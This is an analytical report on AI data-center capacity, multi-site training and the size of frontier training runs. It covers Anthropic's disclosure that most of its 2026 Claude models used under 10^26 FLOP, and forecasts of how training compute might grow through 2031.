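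The last reason is that chips improve. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* suggests that OpenAI gave up the Abilene expansion to focus on sites for newer chips. That explanation isn't very convincing on its own, because the expansion could have newer chips too. Epoch AI projects 1.5 million H100 equivalents there by late 2027, with nearly twice as much computing power per watt as in OpenAI's eight buildings.

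Waiting for newer chips can greatly increase a building's computing power. At Fairwater Wisconsin, Epoch AI assumes about 1,200 H100e per megawatt in the first two buildings, the second of which is due in February 2027, and 2,400 in the nine due in May 2028. If an owner left a building empty for those 15 months instead of filling it with the older chips, it would have twice the computing power once filled. The newer chips would overtake the older ones in total computation around August 2029.

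AI developers mostly don't wait for better chips, because they need compute now for customers and for the next model. Abilene's owners filled all eight buildings with Blackwell chips while the newer Rubin chips were on their way. The prospect of better chips is a good reason not to order everything at once, but it looks more like a benefit of building in stages than the cause.

Another, simpler reason for building in stages is that the number of workers is limited. In January 2026, Abilene's third building had all its cooling equipment and the fourth had about 80% of its chillers, while the others had few or none. Crews seem to have moved along the row from one building to the next. Opening all the buildings on the same day would have required many more workers or left the first buildings idle until the last were ready.

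### A search for smaller sites

When large projects run late, a developer can look for capacity that is available sooner. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reported in September that both companies were seeking sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their gigawatt projects lagged behind demand. The Information's *AI Infrastructure* had already reported in November 2025 that many gigawatt-size facilities were behind schedule.

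If 20 to 30 megawatts is the IT power and the chips are Blackwells, one such site holds about 24,000 to 36,000 H100e. It would take roughly 30 to 40 such sites to match Abilene. They can't replace the large sites, but an existing building with a power connection can be ready much sooner than a new campus.

Utilities are also more receptive to new small sites. The investor Adam Krupp told Bisnow that utilities respond to a request for 50 to 80 megawatts with "Oh, thank God, you don't want a gigawatt." Utilities often move such projects up the queue because smaller projects are more likely to go ahead.

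Small sites are most obviously useful for serving customers, since a finished model can run on one or a few racks. Whether they can also contribute to training depends on how much data must move between them.

### Training one model at several sites

The usual way to pretrain a model at two sites is to put a complete copy of it at each. The sites process different data, and each calculates how the weights should change. They then exchange these changes and average them, so both copies get the same update and stay identical. One round of this is called a step, and a pretraining run takes many thousands of steps.

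The corrections contain one number per parameter. For a model with a trillion parameters and two bytes per number, each site has to send 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, at every step. If a step takes five seconds, the connection must carry 3.2 terabits per second in each direction. Larger sites can shorten the steps, which then requires a faster connection.

Distance between sites adds little delay when they exchange data only once per training step. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through fiber, a tiny fraction of a five-second step. Splitting individual layers between sites would make training far too slow, because the chips would have to wait for a message from the other site several times per layer. Developers therefore keep each copy of the model within one site.

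If one site is slower or breaks down, the other also has to wait before it can finish its training step. Researchers have tried letting each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before averaging the copies. This reduces traffic between the sites in proportion to the number of steps, but the copies diverge in the meantime, and the resulting model may be worse.

Google trained its first Gemini models, released in 2023, at several sites. It grouped its TPUs into pods of 4,096, split the model among the chips within each pod, and divided the training data between pods. At each training step, the pods exchanged their corrections to the model, including between data centers. OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters to train GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

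By 2026, the large companies had built much of what this method needs. Microsoft has designed its Fairwater sites to work together over a dedicated network, which it advertised in 2025 as carrying up to 400 terabits per second. That is over a hundred times what the example above requires, though the figure is for the whole network, not one connection. Nvidia has added support for links between data centers to its communication software. Amazon's Project Rainier, which includes New Carlisle, is spread over three states, according to *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025).

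None of this proves that developers now train their largest models across distant sites, because they rarely reveal where a model was trained and a network between sites is useful for other work too. SpaceXAI's trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its newer data centers suggests that training across sites is still difficult when the chips don't match.

In November 2025, Epoch AI guessed that training at a single site would remain the norm for two years. It expected the largest run in late 2027 to need about 2.5 million H100e if the fivefold trend continued. Fairwater Wisconsin was supposed to have twice that by then, but it is now likely to have only 889,000, and Hyperion is likely to have none. Colossus 2 should have 1.82 million, but SpaceXAI rents part of it to Anthropic. A developer that wants to stay on the trend may therefore have to combine sites or train for longer.

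Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites because generating attempts and updating the model are separate jobs. One site can do all the updating and periodically send new weights to the others. The other sites use these weights to attempt tasks, then send back the text of their attempts and the scores.

The weights of the same trillion-parameter model take up 1 terabyte at 8 bits each. Sending them to another site every ten minutes requires about 13 gigabits per second, around 1/240 of the bandwidth in the pretraining example. A million attempts of 10,000 tokens each take up less space than the weights, about 40 gigabytes at four bytes per token.

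The sites don't have to run in sync either. If one stops, the others can keep generating attempts. But their copies of the model are always a little out of date, and training on attempts from a model that is too old can make learning less stable. The site that updates the weights also still needs a fast internal network, as in pretraining. Within those limits, a developer could use even a 20-megawatt site for much of the work, since generating attempts often takes most of the compute in RL.

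## How large the training runs of 2025 and 2026 have been

The largest known training run produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and Epoch AI still listed as the record in mid-2026. Epoch AI estimates that the run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, used roughly 246 million hours of H100 time, and cost about $490 million. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have supplied that much computing in six days.

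### Where a developer's compute goes

Much of a developer's fleet serves users, and the rest goes to research and development (R&D). The run that produces a released model, usually called the final training run, is only the last step of R&D. Before it starts, developers test ideas in smaller experiments, use existing models to write synthetic training data, and train models they never release.

OpenAI's spending in 2024 is the best-documented example. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on compute to serve its users and about $5 billion on compute for R&D. Only about $500 million of the R&D money paid for the final training runs of the models it released from April 2024 to March 2025, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. That is about 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending.

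Part of the $5 billion is a guess, because OpenAI counted $1 billion of research compute in its 2024 accounts but was spreading the cost over "multiple years." Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the actual spending $2 billion and final runs about 10% of R&D compute. Other assumptions change that share little, to about 7% if OpenAI spread the cost over four years and 12% if it didn't spread it at all.

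Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their R&D compute spending. Both had published most of their models, so *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) could estimate the cost of their final training runs and compare it with the disclosed spending.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
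|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is the least certain. About 40% of its estimated training costs come from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, close to those of the other two companies.

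Denain and Wu expected developers behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy what already works and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle whether it is right.

These are all shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because engineers tune them to keep the chips busy, while chips used for research often sit idle between experiments or after a failed job.

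The split between R&D and serving users varies more among companies. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly in 2025. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on serving users that year, according to Epoch AI, which took the figures from press reports of the company's projections. That puts R&D at about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending. R&D made up 79% of compute spending at MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025 and 95% at Z.ai in the first half of the year, when both companies still had little revenue.

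Anthropic has since published a few details of how it divides its R&D compute. In one week of July 2026, about 6% went to safety work and about 12% to research driven by AI, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Neither figure shows how much went to final training runs.

### What the fivefold trend is based on

Epoch AI's estimate that training compute has grown 5× a year since 2020 describes only the largest runs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* defines frontier models as language models that were among the top five by training compute when they were released, regardless of their benchmark results.

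The estimates are good for some models. Meta published the parameter and token counts of Llama 3.1 405B, which give 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Sometimes a developer reveals only roughly what a run cost. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch AI inferred a ninefold range, between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

When Epoch AI has only a model's benchmark scores to work from, it fits a curve for each benchmark showing how scores rise with compute among models whose compute it knows. It then finds the amount of compute that matches the model's score on each benchmark and takes the median of these estimates.

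Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute it already knew, estimating each one's compute from a fit to the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, the estimate was 4.6 times too high. An overestimate is to be expected for an efficient developer, because a model that scores well for its size looks as if it took more compute than it did.

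Epoch AI doesn't use this method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their benchmark scores also depend on how much computing they do per answer. It also decided against using the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro because training techniques had improved since the comparison models were trained. For most leading models since late 2024, outsiders therefore have neither the hardware details nor a usable estimate from benchmarks.

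| Model | Released | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | xAI's statements about chips and training time |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | Reported cost |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with other models |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Comparison with other models |
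| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Scaled up from Grok 3 |

The benchmark-based estimate for GPT-4.5 is probably much too low. In its study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilization, that comes to between 1.2 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or two to nine times the benchmark-based estimate. Epoch AI preferred the hardware details in that study because it had better evidence for them.

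The Grok estimates are also uncertain, although Epoch AI grades the Grok 3 estimate as high-precision. xAI has said Grok 3 used ten times as much compute as Grok 2. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 2 used 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so Grok 3 would have used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a third less than the figure in the table.

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and 246 million H100-hours, but warns that xAI's public statements were often vague. The two figures imply a utilization of 57% if xAI trained in 16-bit numbers, which is above the usual range, or 29% if it trained in 8-bit numbers. Either xAI did much of the training in 8-bit numbers, or one of the two figures is inaccurate.

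GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a drop Epoch AI attributes mainly to reinforcement learning. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. Then they found ways to improve models far more with the same amount of later training. In Epoch AI's rough example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training using the new methods could match one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training using the old ones.

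OpenAI applied the new methods to a model smaller than GPT-4.5 and scaled up the later training as far as it could. Using a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments, data and time, and OpenAI's competitors were catching up.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Developers usually keep the size of their training runs secret. On December 4, 2026, two of Anthropic's founders wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

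Sam McCandlish made the same statement on X. He wrote that the models below 10^26 include some "that have pushed the frontier of capabilities," and that many used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, notes that Anthropic had clarified that the totals include RL.

At 16-bit precision and 40% utilization, 25,000 H100s take about four months to perform 10^26 FLOP. At $2 per H100-hour, that costs around $140 million, or about 1.4% of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 could have performed 10^26 FLOP in two and a half days.

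A FLOP total can understate the hardware a training run needs. In RL, the model spends much of its time generating attempts, which leaves much of the chips' arithmetic capacity unused. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 5–20% for RL, compared with 15–35% for pretraining on the chips that Chinese companies use, which have slower links between them. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining at 40% utilization and 10^25 for RL at 10%, RL makes up a ninth of the FLOP but takes a third of the chip time.

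The disclosure is consistent with what is known about Anthropic's spending in 2025. If the company put 10% of its $4.1 billion of R&D compute into final runs, as OpenAI did the year before, it spent $410 million on them. At $2 per H100-hour, 16-bit precision and 40% utilization, that buys about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP for all the models from about a year's work. The total would be higher if Anthropic spent a larger share than OpenAI or trained in 8-bit precision, but it is still plausible that most of its models stayed below 10^26 FLOP.

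Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public and would like to look efficient, so the statement serves its interests. But McCandlish acknowledged that releasing the information would hurt the company somewhat competitively, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said its importance for regulation and for judging the pace of AI development outweighed that harm.

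Anthropic gave no figures for individual models, and its statement covers only "most" of them. Small models released in 2026, such as Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, count as much as the flagships. The statement could therefore be true even if every model in the Fable and Mythos series, probably Anthropic's largest, was above 10^26.

The statement also covers only released models. Anthropic had three stronger models for internal use between August and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Any of them may have used more compute.

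Another uncertainty is what counts as part of a run. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, the smaller model benefits from the large model's training compute, but its own FLOP total may include none of it. Epoch AI raised this problem in 2025, and it also applies to the Claude models. Anthropic may have needed a larger model to build one whose own total is below 10^26 FLOP.

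### How one estimate changed

Vladimir Nesov, who has published detailed estimates of frontier models on LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure, he worked out in a reply to backslashN which of his assumptions would have to change if the real figure was a quarter of that.

| | Original guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
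| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Chips used for the run | about 50,000 H100s | about 25,000 H100s |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | about 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Utilization when serving users | 60–70% | about 40% |

Multiplying parameters by tokens per parameter gives 78 trillion training tokens under the original guess and 27 trillion under the revised one. The usual formula for training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, then lowers the estimate for the run from 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP to 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

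The hardware assumptions lead to the same reduction, because half as many chips, each running at half the speed in the 16-bit format, do a quarter of the work in the same time. Both versions of the run would take about three months at 40% utilization. Nesov had expected 8-bit training partly because Nvidia's new Rubin chips are much better suited to it.

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more data. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters is the one that gives the lowest pretraining loss. Nesov previously estimated this ratio at 120 for a mixture-of-experts model that uses an eighth of its parameters for each token, but he now guesses 60.

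The utilization in the last row is for running the finished model, not for training it. Nesov works out the cost of producing a token from Anthropic's prices and profit margins, then uses that cost to work out the model's size. The cost rises with the number of active parameters and falls with utilization, so a model with 450 billion active parameters at 40% utilization would cost Anthropic nearly the same per token as one with 650 billion at 65% (450/0.4 = 1,125 and 650/0.65 = 1,000).

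So Anthropic's prices were compatible with both versions, and outsiders had no good way to choose between them. Nesov picked the revised figures to fit the disclosure, so they aren't independent support for it, but they show how several reasonable assumptions can combine to produce a fourfold error.

He reads the statement as covering only some Opus models, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0, so he didn't lower his guesses for every Claude model. Fable, Mythos and probably Opus 5.5 may have used more than 10^26 FLOP. He uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP at 16 bits as an illustration for the first Fable 5, but there is no direct evidence for that number.

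Nesov also suspects that some releases did not come from new runs. Fable 5.2, for instance, may be the first Fable 5 with further pretraining. If so, Anthropic did fewer large runs in 2026 than its list of models suggests.

### Whether training runs still grow fivefold a year

The compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year until early 2025. Growth at that rate from GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP would put the largest run at 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3. Grok 4, five months later, used about 60% of the compute expected from the trend. No known run has used more since.

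Training compute has grown much more slowly for most of Anthropic's models. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, took an estimated 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At the trend rate of 5× a year, Anthropic would have reached 6 × 10^26 FLOP by June 2026, when it released Fable 5. A model below 10^26 FLOP at that date would mean compute had grown by at most 2.3× a year. The Claude 3 Opus estimate is based on benchmarks and could easily be too high. If it was too high by a factor of 2.2, the method's average error, the limit rises to 3.2× a year, still below the trend.

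Anthropic's largest models are harder to judge. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the figure Nesov uses as an illustration, the compute used in Anthropic's largest run would have grown 3.7× a year since Claude 3 Opus, or 5.2× a year using the lower estimate for Claude 3 Opus. The disclosure therefore doesn't rule out that Anthropic's few largest runs have kept up with the trend.

It can't settle the question for the industry either. Models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP used less than a fifth of Grok 4's training compute and would probably not be among the top five, so they wouldn't affect Epoch AI's trend line. They are also weak evidence about the runs of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. McCandlish said that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data but believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If he is right, competitors with models of similar quality used more compute.

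A better reason to doubt the trend is that no model has set a new record. To keep up with fivefold annual growth from Grok 4, a developer would have had to release a model trained with about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, nearly ten times as much as Grok 4. At 8-bit precision and 40% utilization, that would take about 590,000 H100e running for four months. Colossus 2 has had more than enough chips for this since June, though SpaceXAI may not have been able to use all of them.

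Still, long gaps between records have happened before. Google's Gemini Ultra held the record for 14 months, until Grok 3 beat it with nine times as much compute. Grok 4's record has stood for 17 months. Developers also disclose less than they used to, so one of the leading models of 2026 could have used more compute than Grok 4 without outsiders knowing.

The compute used in the largest training run grew about 4.2× a year from GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4 in July 2025, within Epoch AI's interval of 4× to 6×. If no model released in the 17 months after Grok 4 used more compute, the rate from GPT-3 to December 2026 drops to 3.1×.

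In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that the slow growth in training compute among the best models would be temporary. RL compute was still small, so developers could increase it many times over without making their runs much larger. By one estimate, it was growing tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months, and each further tripling would then greatly increase the total. Epoch AI thought this pace could not last much more than a year, and that total training compute would then probably return to its earlier growth rate.

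More than a year later, most new Claude models were still below 10^26, even with RL included. Anthropic, at least, doesn't seem to have needed the return to larger runs that Epoch AI expected. Kaplan argues that methods are improving so quickly that a developer could stay at the frontier in future without any single run exceeding 10^26, even without limiting the pace of its own research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

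A forecast of the number of large models now looks high as well. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one. The forecast counts a base model and its later versions only once, so Anthropic's many releases would have added only a few to the total. But Anthropic is a leading developer, and the fact that its models mostly stay below the threshold makes the conservative scenario more likely.

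Epoch AI last updated its page on AI trends on November 5, 2026, a month before Anthropic's disclosure, and still gave growth of 5× a year. Even if Epoch lowers its estimates for the Claude models, that rate may barely change, because it depends on the largest runs. A confirmed figure for one of OpenAI's or Google's 2026 flagship models would be a much better test of the trend.

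## What training runs are possible in 2027 and 2028

Colossus 2, the largest data center in late 2026, has enough chips to train a model with about fifty times the 10^26 FLOP that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. But developers may choose to pay for runs many times smaller than the hardware allows.

### What one site could do

If all 1.5 million H100e at Colossus 2 trained one model for 100 days, in 16-bit numbers and at 40% utilization, they would perform:

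1.5 × 10^6 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 5.1 × 10^27 FLOP

In 8-bit numbers the total doubles. The table repeats the calculation for the largest sites that Epoch AI expects by the end of 2028.

| Site | Date | Capacity (H100e) | 100 days at 16 bits (FLOP) | 100 days at 8 bits (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Late November 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.1 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^28 |
| Colossus 2 | Early 2027 | 1.82 million | 6.2 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^28 |
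| Fairwater Wisconsin | May 2028 | 4.53 million | 1.5 × 10^28 | 3.1 × 10^28 |
| Hyperion | End of 2028 | 2.84 million | 9.7 × 10^27 | 1.9 × 10^28 |

The 16-bit figures for 2028 are probably too high. Nvidia's Rubin chips are more than four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so a site full of them has less than half the 16-bit speed you would calculate from its H100e count.

The Colossus 2 figures overstate the compute available to any one developer, because SpaceX has rented out much of the site. Judging by what the tenants pay, Anthropic has around 660,000 H100e there, Google perhaps 280,000 and SpaceXAI roughly half a million. In 100 days at 16-bit precision, Anthropic's share could perform 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP and SpaceXAI's 1.7 × 10^27. SpaceXAI installed the chips in several clusters, and outsiders don't know whether a single training run can use them all.

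Epoch AI earlier forecast that Hyperion would have 3.7 million H100e by January 2028, enough for a run of 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days at 16 bits. Going from 1.5 million to 3.7 million in 14 months would mean growing about 2.2× a year, far below the fivefold trend in training runs. Its newer forecast is 2.84 million, and that capacity would come too late for a model released in 2028. Fairwater Wisconsin is now more likely to hold the record that year, and getting from Colossus 2 to Fairwater's 4.53 million by May 2028 also takes growth of about 2.2× a year.

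Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, was more optimistic in June. He expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, after which Hyperion and the QTS campus in Cedar Rapids would bring the record back to its trend. Both projects have since fallen behind.

To continue the trend of fivefold growth per year from Grok 4, a developer would have to release a model trained with 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP at the end of 2027 and one trained with 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP at the end of 2028. At 8-bit precision and 40% utilization, the first model would take 3.6 million H100e for 100 days, and the second would take 18 million for the same time. No single site will have close to 18 million H100e. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2027 would also be too small if it has 12 gigawatts of Blackwell chips, which is about 14.5 million H100e.

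### What a developer would choose

Using all of Colossus 2 for 100 days takes 3.6 billion H100-hours, which cost about $7 billion at $2 an hour. Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, so a leading developer could afford such a run. But final runs made up only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. At that ratio, a $7 billion run would be part of about $70 billion in R&D compute spending, more than OpenAI planned to spend on all its compute in 2026.

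A large model also costs more to run for each customer, and a failed training run of this size would waste months. Developers who can get the same improvement from better methods have little reason to attempt one.

Anthropic nevertheless seems to be preparing a much larger run than most of those behind its 2026 models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei had already called for slower AI development in a September essay.

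Amodei didn't say how large the run would be. Nesov, in his reply to backslashN, guesses about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP at 16 bits, a quarter of the 6 × 10^27 at 8 bits he had previously expected. He also cut his estimates for the Opus 4 models by a factor of four.

Anthropic's planned spending is enough for a run of that size. It has committed to pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. If 60% of that goes to R&D, as in 2025, and 10% of the R&D money goes to final runs, Anthropic will spend about $4.2 billion on them. At $2 per H100-hour, that buys 3 × 10^27 FLOP at 16 bits, twice what Nesov's run would need. The real amount could easily be smaller, because Anthropic has far more customers to serve than in 2025 and pays more than $2 for some of its compute.

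A run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP needs about 440,000 H100e for 100 days. That is between 6% and 14% of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2026, depending on which forecast is right.

The run would not be a step change by either of two comparisons. If Anthropic releases the model in June 2027, the fivefold trend from Grok 4 predicts 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP for that date, about seven times the run's compute. Compared with Anthropic's own models, the run would be almost exactly on a fivefold trend if Fable 5 took the 3 × 10^26 FLOP that Nesov uses as an illustration.

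The delay hardly affects the size of the run. In six weeks, a trend of 5× a year rises by 20%, and a fleet that grows fourfold a year gains 17%. Anthropic could therefore start with more chips than it would have had in November. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later training anyway, which outsiders can't rule out.

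### Forecasts beyond the next run

Before Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov estimated how large the biggest pretraining run might be each year until 2031. He assumed that a leading company would have 10 gigawatts of compute by the end of 2027 and 40 by the end of 2030. He also assumed that the company would use between a tenth and a third of its capacity for the run, which would last three months at 40% utilization with 8-bit arithmetic.

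| Year of model | Power for pretraining | FLOP at 8 bits | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3 × 10^27 | – |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6 × 10^27 | 4.6× |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2 × 10^28 | 3.3× |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8 × 10^28 | 4× |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 1 × 10^29 | 1.3× |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10^29 | 2.2× |

Growth averages 2.8× a year. Nesov has since divided his 2027 figure by four, and his illustrative figure for Fable 5 is also about a quarter of the 2026 entry. If the later entries are too high by the same factor, the largest run of 2028 will be about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Colossus 2 could already do a run that size.

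Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be if a developer were willing to pay for it, and concluded that 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be feasible by the end of the decade. Reaching that size from Grok 4 by the end of 2030 takes growth of only 3× a year. At 5× a year, the largest run would be fifteen times larger than that, so Epoch AI's own estimate doesn't support extending the fivefold trend to 2030.

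According to Epoch AI, the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars if the trends up to 2025 continued. Epoch AI assumes 2,400 H100e per megawatt for Fairwater Wisconsin's later buildings. At that rate, 9 gigawatts would power about 22 million H100e, which could perform 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days at 8-bit precision. That is close to the limit Epoch AI found.

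Developers publish plans for power but not for training runs. OpenAI plans to go from about 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027 to 30 in 2030, which is only about 1.36× a year. Its compute per watt improved by a third each year between 2023 and 2025, and if that continues, its total compute will grow about 1.8× a year. But OpenAI has raised its plans before and could do so again.

### Why the developers' growth may have to slow

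The growth of the largest developers could slow even if the world keeps making chips as fast as it does now. Epoch AI set out the argument in May 2026:

1. The leading developers' compute is growing faster than the world's supply.
2. At the end of 2025, they already used a large part of that supply, though probably less than half.
3. Their share can't exceed 100%.

Therefore their growth must at some point fall to the growth rate of the world's supply.

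If the five leading developers have 45% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and their compute grows 4× a year while the world's grows 2.5×, their share grows by a factor of 4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6 each year. They would use all of the world's compute after log(1 ÷ 0.45) ÷ log 1.6 ≈ 1.7 years, in September 2027.

The starting share depends on how quickly buyers install their chips. By Epoch AI's later estimates, the five developers had a total of 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million H100e were running worldwide if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The five developers' share was therefore 38% or 51%. The result also depends on how fast the world's supply grows:

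| Share at the end of 2025 | Years to 100% if supply grows 2.5× a year | Years to 100% if supply grows 3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 45% | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 51% | 1.4 | 2.3 |

The world's installed compute roughly tripled in 2025, but the 2.5× column is becoming more realistic because quarterly chip sales have grown at that rate since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

OpenAI's compute grew faster than the world's total in 2025, and on the available estimates Anthropic's did too. For 2026 there are only forecasts. If chip sales stay on trend, about 42 million H100e will be running worldwide at the end of the year. The forecasts for OpenAI and Anthropic add up to between 8.6 and 13.5 million, or 21–32% of that, compared with 18% a year earlier. At the low end, the two companies' compute would grow only slightly faster than the world's, while at the high end their share would rise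 faster than in the worked example.

The leaders' share of the world's computing power can't exceed 100%, and the practical limit is well below that. Meta and Google need chips for advertising and recommendations, about a tenth of the world's computing power has gone to China, and smaller developers need chips to serve their own customers. If the limit is 70%, the leaders in the worked example reach it in 11 months. They could still expand after that, but they would have to outbid other buyers for each additional chip, and prices would rise. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had already risen about 30% that year.

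The supply of compute could also grow faster, because developers can spend their fast-growing revenue on more factories and data centers. But Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Once the leading developers can no longer take a larger share of that supply, fourfold annual growth would require this spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would exceed $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

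The argument applies to fleets, and training runs could keep to the old trend for two or three years after fleets slow down. At the end of 2025, a run as large as Grok 4's would have used OpenAI's whole fleet for six days, which is 6% of what the fleet could do in 100 days. If fleets grow 2.5× a year and the largest runs grow 5×, that share doubles every year, to 12% at the end of 2026, 24% at the end of 2027 and 48% at the end of 2028. To keep to the trend, developers would have to give up experiments or customers, and nothing in their recent behavior suggests that they want to.

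### How long a run can last

A developer can also increase a run's compute without adding chips by training for longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3× to 1.5×. It also calculated that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile.

The reason is that a developer who waits can start with better methods and better chips. Suppose it has to finish by a fixed date. If methods and chips together improve at a rate g, a run of length L must start L years before that date, with methods and chips that are worse by a factor of e^(−gL). The value of the run is then proportional to:

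L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve 3× a year and chips 1.35×, so waiting a year makes the same run 4.05 times as effective. That gives g = ln 4.05 ≈ 1.4, so the best length is 1/1.4 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

The gains from a longer run shrink well before that point. By the same formula, a six-month run is worth 41% more than a three-month run but takes twice the chip time. Extending it to 8.6 months adds only another 6%, and a full year is slightly worse than six months. If methods improve 6× a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length falls to 5.7 months.

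If past trends continue, the longest runs will reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Without that contribution, growth would slow from 5× to about 3.6× a year (5 ÷ 1.4), unless developers compensated by using more chips.

Developers can get around the limit by adding new chips during a run or spreading it over several clusters. They can also keep pretraining a model they have already released, as Nesov suspects both OpenAI and Anthropic do, and apply better methods as they go. The formula assumes that a developer fixes its methods at the start, so it doesn't describe this kind of training well. It does suggest that a developer should prefer runs of a few months when the race is close and its methods are improving quickly. Nesov's path to 2031 assumes three months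 throughout, so a limit on run length wouldn't change his figures.

### Money

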